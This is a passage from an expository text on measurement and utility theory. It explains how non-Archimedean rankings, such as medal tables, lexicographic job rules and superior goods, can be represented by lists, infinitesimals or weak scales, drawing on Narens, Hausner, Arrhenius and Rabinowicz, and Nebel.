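| All real numbers | no | no |

For integers, we can set v₁(m) = m and v₂(n) = n/(2 + 2|n|). We used the same formula for medals, but there it was only an ordinal scale because two silvers had to be worth twice as much as one. Here, the values of leave don't have to increase in equal steps, so the scale is far from unique. Any increasing v₂ will do if its values never differ by as much as one step in salary.

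If salary and leave take only rational values, the set of jobs is countable, so an ordinal scale exists. But any rise in salary, however small, more than makes up for having 20 days of leave instead of 30, so it must be worth more than the extra 10 days. We can fit any number of such rises between £30,000 and £31,000, so the difference in value between these salaries would have to be infinite. The version of the Archimedean axiom Narens uses, which doesn't require equal steps, rules out this case.

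For real numbers, suppose that a function u represented the ranking. For any salary r, the job with 30 days of leave is better than the job with 20, so we can choose a rational number q(r) between u(r, 20) and u(r, 30). If r is lower than s, then

q(r) < u(r, 30) < u(s, 20) < q(s).

Different salaries therefore correspond to different rational numbers. But there are uncountably many real-valued salaries and only countably many rational numbers, so u cannot exist. The argument needs only two amounts of leave, as long as salary can take every real value.

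### Ordered lists of numbers

If one number is not enough, we can use a list of numbers. We compare two lists by their first entries, and look at the second entries only if the first are equal. The medal totals are already lists of this kind, and they add entry by entry.

In 1954 the mathematician Melvin Hausner dropped continuity from von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for preferences over lotteries. He showed that expected utility can still represent these preferences, but its values lie in an ordered vector space instead of the real numbers. With finitely many outcomes, these values can be finite lists of real numbers.

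Return to the person who would not give up £5 for a lottery between £10 and death, however small the chance of death. We can give £10, £5 and death the utilities (1, 10), (1, 5) and (0, 0), and average each entry separately. A lottery with probability p of death, and £10 otherwise, is then worth

(1 − p, 10 − 10p),

which ranks below (1, 5) for every p above zero. Substitution still holds, because mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery multiplies every entry of the difference between them by the same positive number.

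Few people seem to rank any reduction in the risk of death above any amount of money. Someone who did would consider money only when two options carried exactly the same risk. Even crossing a road to reach a cheaper shop slightly changes that risk, so money would hardly ever affect their choices. People who cross the road to save £5 either accept the trade-off or overlook the risk.

Carlson (2010), in *Generalized extensive measurement for lexicographic orders*, extended the theory of joining objects to rankings of this kind. Carlson (2011), in *Non-Archimedean extensive measurement with incomparability*, also allowed for objects that cannot be compared, and obtained a counterpart of the usual representation and uniqueness theorem.

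Counting can still work within classes of improvements. Two improvements belong to the same class if enough copies of the smaller one add up to at least the larger. One silver and fifty silvers belong to the same class, but a silver and a gold do not. In *Measurement Without Archimedean Axioms*, Narens chooses a unit in each class and measures every improvement by its ratio to the unit of its own class. If the units are one silver and one gold, seven silvers get the number 7 and two golds get 2. Two golds with seven silvers also get 2, because adding something from a lower class doesn't change the number.

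Each class has its own ratio scale, and we can choose the units independently. We can say that six silvers are worth twice as much as three, but no number expresses how many silvers a gold is worth.

A list keeps the information about silvers that this method leaves out. To see how unique the lists are, let φ be any additive and order-preserving way of assigning two-entry lists to medal totals. Write

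φ(1, 0) = (a, b) and φ(0, 1) = (c, d).

If c were positive, enough silvers would outrank a gold, and if it were negative, a silver would be a loss. So c = 0, and d must be positive. The number a must be positive too, since otherwise enough silvers would again outrank a gold. Therefore

φ(g, s) = (ag, bg + ds), with a > 0 and d > 0.

This leaves more freedom than a ratio scale. We can choose separate units for gold and silver, and we can add any multiple of the first entry to the second. For example, (g, s + 5g) works as well as (g, s), although it assigns (1, 5) to one gold and no silvers. Differences between second entries are therefore meaningful only for totals with the same number of golds. When we use the lists to value the two Games separately, we can also choose a different zero list for each.

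### Numbers with infinitesimals

We can also write the list (g, s) as a single number, g + sε, where ε is an infinitesimal, a number greater than zero but smaller than every positive real number. Since nε is less than 1 for every whole number n, no number of silvers is worth as much as a gold. The same method works for the rule about jobs. If r is the salary and q the amount of leave, r + qε is an additive scale even when r and q can take all real values, a case in which no real-valued scale exists.

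In *Minimal Conditions for Additive Conjoint Measurement and Qualitative Probability*, Narens proves that any ranking satisfying all the cancellation conditions has an additive representation in some extension of the real numbers. The theorem requires neither solvability nor the Archimedean axiom.

The proof combines the real-valued scales that Scott's theorem provides for finite sets. For medals, one such scale is g + s/N, which correctly ranks any two totals whose silvers differ by fewer than N. No single N is large enough for all totals, but for any particular comparison, every large enough N works. We therefore represent each total by its values on all of these scales, for N = 1, 2, 3 and so on:

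- one gold is 1, 1, 1, 1, …
- one silver is 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4, …
- five silvers are 5, 5/2, 5/3, 5/4, …

One sequence counts as larger than another if it is larger in "most" places. An ultrafilter specifies which sets of places count as most. Exactly one of any set and its complement counts, and if two sets count, so does their overlap. We choose an ultrafilter that counts every set with only finitely many places missing. Five silvers are then less than a gold, because their sequence is below 1 from the sixth place on. The sequence for any other number of silvers also stays below 1 from some place on, so the sequence for one silver behaves like ε.

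In his 1975 book *Non-Archimedean Utility Theory*, Heinz Skala applied number systems of this kind to utility.

Preferences determine a scale with infinitesimals less fully than they determine an interval scale. Even if we set the value of having no medals to 0 and the value of one gold to 1, a silver can be worth ε, 2ε or ε², and changing the zero and unit does not turn one of these scales into another. Two silvers are still worth exactly twice as much as one on every scale, but other ratios vary. The ratio of a gold with three silvers to a gold alone is 1 + 3ε on one scale and 1 + 3ε² on another, but it varies only by an infinitesimal amount. The ratio of a gold to a silver is always infinite, but which infinite number depends on the scale.

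These systems also contain infinitely many classes. For example, √ε is infinitely larger than ε and infinitely smaller than 1. Narens shows that there is always another class between any two.

In *Formal Power Series Representations in Probability and Expected Utility Theory*, Pedersen and Alexander (2025) combine the advantages of lists and infinitesimals. Their numbers are sums such as 3 + 2ε − 5ε², which can have infinitely many terms and other kinds of exponents. We compare two sums by their coefficients at the lowest exponent where they differ, just as we compare two lists by their first differing entry. But we can also multiply and divide these sums. Pedersen and Alexander prove that every totally ordered vector space can be embedded in such a system. If the only exponent is zero, the sums are ordinary real numbers, and Hölder's theorem follows as a special case.

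They apply the result to preferences between gambles. Roughly, a person's preferences are coherent if no combination of exchanges they accept leaves them with something plainly worse than what they gave up. Any complete and coherent ranking of a suitable set of gambles can be represented by expected values in an extension of the real numbers. If we count a gamble as plainly worse when it is never better and sometimes worse, every possible event must have a positive, though possibly infinitesimal, probability. Koopman's ranking of possible events above impossible ones then has a numerical representation.

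### Letting unequal things share a number

A third approach keeps the real numbers but may not preserve every strict preference. Every finite number in Narens's system is infinitely close to exactly one real number. If we replace each value by that real number, g + sε becomes g. The values are still additive, and a better total never gets a lower number than a worse one, but the two may get the same number.

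Narens proves that a scale of this weaker kind exists for any ranking that satisfies the cancellation conditions, provided no level differs from the others by infinitely many units. If every interval can also be divided into smaller parts in a suitable way, the scale is unique once we have chosen the zeros and the unit. Neither result requires the Archimedean axiom.

Brent Mundy argues in *Faithful representation, physical extensive measurement theory and archimedean axioms* (1987) that physics needs only conditions close to these. He treats physical quantities as real features of the world, not just summaries of observations, and asks which conditions we have reason to impose on their scales. His answer is related to weak extensive measurement, in which two objects can have the same number without being tied. It then follows, without the Archimedean axiom, that scales exist and are unique,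 and he concludes that physics gives no reason to assume the axiom.

For the rods with drops of paint, a weak scale would measure length and ignore the paint. This would matter little in physics if no instrument could detect an infinitesimal difference, but the loss can be serious for preferences. The sports minister strictly prefers a gold with five silvers to a gold alone, and a scale that gives both the same number misrepresents that preference.

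Narens, by contrast, thinks there are reasonable grounds for the Archimedean axiom in most physical sciences. But he considers it "highly dubious" in the social sciences, especially for utility and subjective probability.

### Goods that no amount of a lesser good can match

The axiom seems to fit many everyday choices. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz (2015), in *Value Superiority*, give the example of someone who prefers a week in Stockholm to a week in Copenhagen but would probably change their mind if we added enough days to the Copenhagen trip.

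But many philosophers have held that enough of one good can be better than any amount of another. Knutsson traces the idea at least to Francis Hutcheson in the eighteenth century. W. D. Ross thought that no amount of pleasure equals any amount of virtue. James Griffin found it plausible that fifty years at a very high level of well-being are better than any number of years barely worth living. Derek Parfit preferred a century of ecstasy to an eternal life in which the only good things are muzak and potatoes.

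Arrhenius and Rabinowicz distinguish strong from weak superiority. A good is strongly superior to another if a single unit of it is better than any number of units of the other. It is weakly superior if some number of units of it is better than any number of units of the other. Ross's view is a claim of strong superiority, and Griffin's is a claim of weak superiority.

Superiority can be compatible with the Archimedean axiom for standard sequences, because repeated units of a good may not be equal steps in value. Suppose the first drab year is worth 1 and each further year is worth half as much as the one before. The total never reaches 2, so a good worth 3 is better than any number of drab years, even though all these values are ordinary real numbers. The philosopher Jonathan Riley argued that a higher pleasure must either be worth some finite amount of a lower one or be infinitely more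 valuable. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz reply that this follows only if value is additive.

Griffin rejects the diminishing-value explanation. He writes that lesser goods can fail to match a greater one "even remaining constant" in value. If we take this to mean that every extra year is an equal improvement, the years form a standard sequence, and his view does violate the axiom.

A view of this kind is hard to combine with independence, the condition that replacing part of a whole with something at least as good never makes the whole worse, and replacing it with something worse always does. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz present a proof by Karsten Klint Jensen that, given independence, weak superiority implies strong superiority. Suppose that 1,000 drab years are at least as good as one excellent year. If we replace fifty excellent years one at a time, each with 1,000 drab years, independence implies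 that the resulting 50,000 drab years are at least as good as the fifty excellent ones. So if fifty excellent years are better than any number of drab years, a single excellent year must also be better than any number of drab years. Someone who accepts Griffin's comparison but not this stronger claim must give up independence.

### Chains of small steps

Suppose there are a hundred levels of well-being, from excellent to drab, each only slightly worse than the one above, and that a year at the top is better than any number of years at the bottom. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz show that, if independence holds, there must be some level at which one year is better than any number of years at the next level down.

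To see why, suppose that ten years at each level were always at least as good as one year at the level above. Then ten years at the second level would be at least as good as one year at the top, and so would a hundred years at the third and 10⁹⁹ years at the bottom. Because 10⁹⁹ is finite, this contradicts the assumption that no number of years at the bottom is as good as one year at the top. The medal totals have such a break. Starting from (1, 0), we can lose one silver at a time forever without reaching (0, 0), so any finite chain between them must include the loss of a gold.

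If we give up independence, this break can disappear. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz give an example with three goods, where each extra unit of a good is worth half as much as the one before:

| Good | Value of one unit | Value of two units | Value of three units | Limit for any number of units |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 7.5 | 8.75 | 10 |
| B | 3 | 4.5 | 5.25 | 6 |
| C | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

One unit of A is better than any number of units of C. But three units of B are better than one of A, and three units of C are better than one of B, so A is not strongly superior to B, nor B to C.

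Weak superiority remains, however. Two units of A are better than any number of units of B, and two units of B are better than any number of units of C. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz prove that, as long as the ranking is a weak order, weak superiority between the ends of a finite chain implies weak superiority between some neighbours. Suppose m units of A are better than any number of units of C. If they are also better than any number of units of B, then A is weakly superior to B. If not, some number of units of B is at least as good as m units of A, and therefore better than any number of units of C, so B is weakly superior to C. For a longer chain, we repeat the argument.

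Among the hundred levels of well-being, then, there must be two adjacent levels where enough years at the higher one are better than any number of years at the lower. We could conclude that there was no superiority to begin with, or accept that a good can be weakly superior to another that is only slightly worse. Arrhenius and Rabinowicz think the answer may depend on the goods. They find superiority hard to believe for pleasures that differ slightly in intensity, but less problematic if well-being also includes goods such as achievement.

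If each additional year adds less value, the second answer is not very strange. Suppose the limits for two neighbouring levels are 4.1 and 4. Enough years at the higher level are then better than any number at the lower, but once there are enough years at the lower level, the difference is at most 0.1. The argument is more troubling for someone who thinks that values add up, because independence then requires a sharp break, and they have to explain why a slight reduction in quality should make an infinite difference.

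### Measuring welfare

In *The Sum of Well-Being*, Nebel (2023) asks what it would mean to add one person's well-being to another's. To define such a sum, we need a way to join the things that are good for people, as we can join rods. One of his proposals is to join segments of a life one after another. Two lives together would then have the same value as one long life made up of a segment as good as the first and a segment as good as the second.

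Segments can be bad as well as good, so Nebel uses a version of the Archimedean axiom that does not require all elements to be positive. If a ≻ b, then for any c and d there must be a whole number n such that

na ∘ c ≽ nb ∘ d.

However much d exceeds c, enough repetitions of the advantage of a over b must make up for it. This version also excludes the rods with drops of paint. If a is a painted rod and b a plain one of the same length, and d is longer than c, then na ∘ c ranks below nb ∘ d for every n. With this axiom, we therefore don't need the separate regularity condition that we needed for Hölder's theorem.

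If the axiom holds for segments of a life, then for any life, however long and wonderful, a life made of enough barely worthwhile segments would be better. Many people will reject this. It is a single-life version of Parfit's Repugnant Conclusion, which says that for any population of people with excellent lives, there is a better population in which everyone's life is barely worth living.

Nebel notes that Carlson's lists of numbers can avoid this result, but that independence remains an obstacle to adding up well-being. Suppose we divide a wonderful life into equally good minutes. If the whole life is better than any number of barely worthwhile segments, Jensen's argument implies that each minute is too, which Nebel finds implausible. He also doubts independence because a life that gets better over time may be preferable to one that gets worse, even if both consist of equally good parts.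 He considers several other ways of joining lives or the goods within them, and remains unsure whether any sum of well-being exists.

Lists have a clearer advantage for ranking whole populations. According to *A Dilemma for Lexical and Archimedean*, views that represent the value of a life by a list can avoid the Repugnant Conclusion while keeping transitivity and separability, the principle that people unaffected by a choice make no difference to which option is better. Nebel's *Totalism Without Repugnance* develops a "lexical-threshold view" on which a population is better exactly when it contains a greater sum of well-being, but the Repugnant Conclusion does not follow. So a totalist, who ranks populations by such sums, doesn't have to accept the Archimedean axiom.

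The axiom does matter for a theorem in Nebel's *Extensive measurement in social choice*, which assumes that well-being satisfies all the axioms for joining and comparing objects. If the ranking of outcomes for society must satisfy them too, classical utilitarianism is the only rule that meets three further conditions. An outcome that is better for everyone must be better overall, the rule must treat people alike, and it must satisfy a weakened form of Arrow's independence of irrelevant alternatives, which limits the information that can affect a comparison. Nebel leaves open whether well-being satisfies the axioms. Someone who agrees with Griffin that enough of a greater good outweighs any amount of a lesser one, even when the lesser good keeps its value, would reject the assumption that it does.
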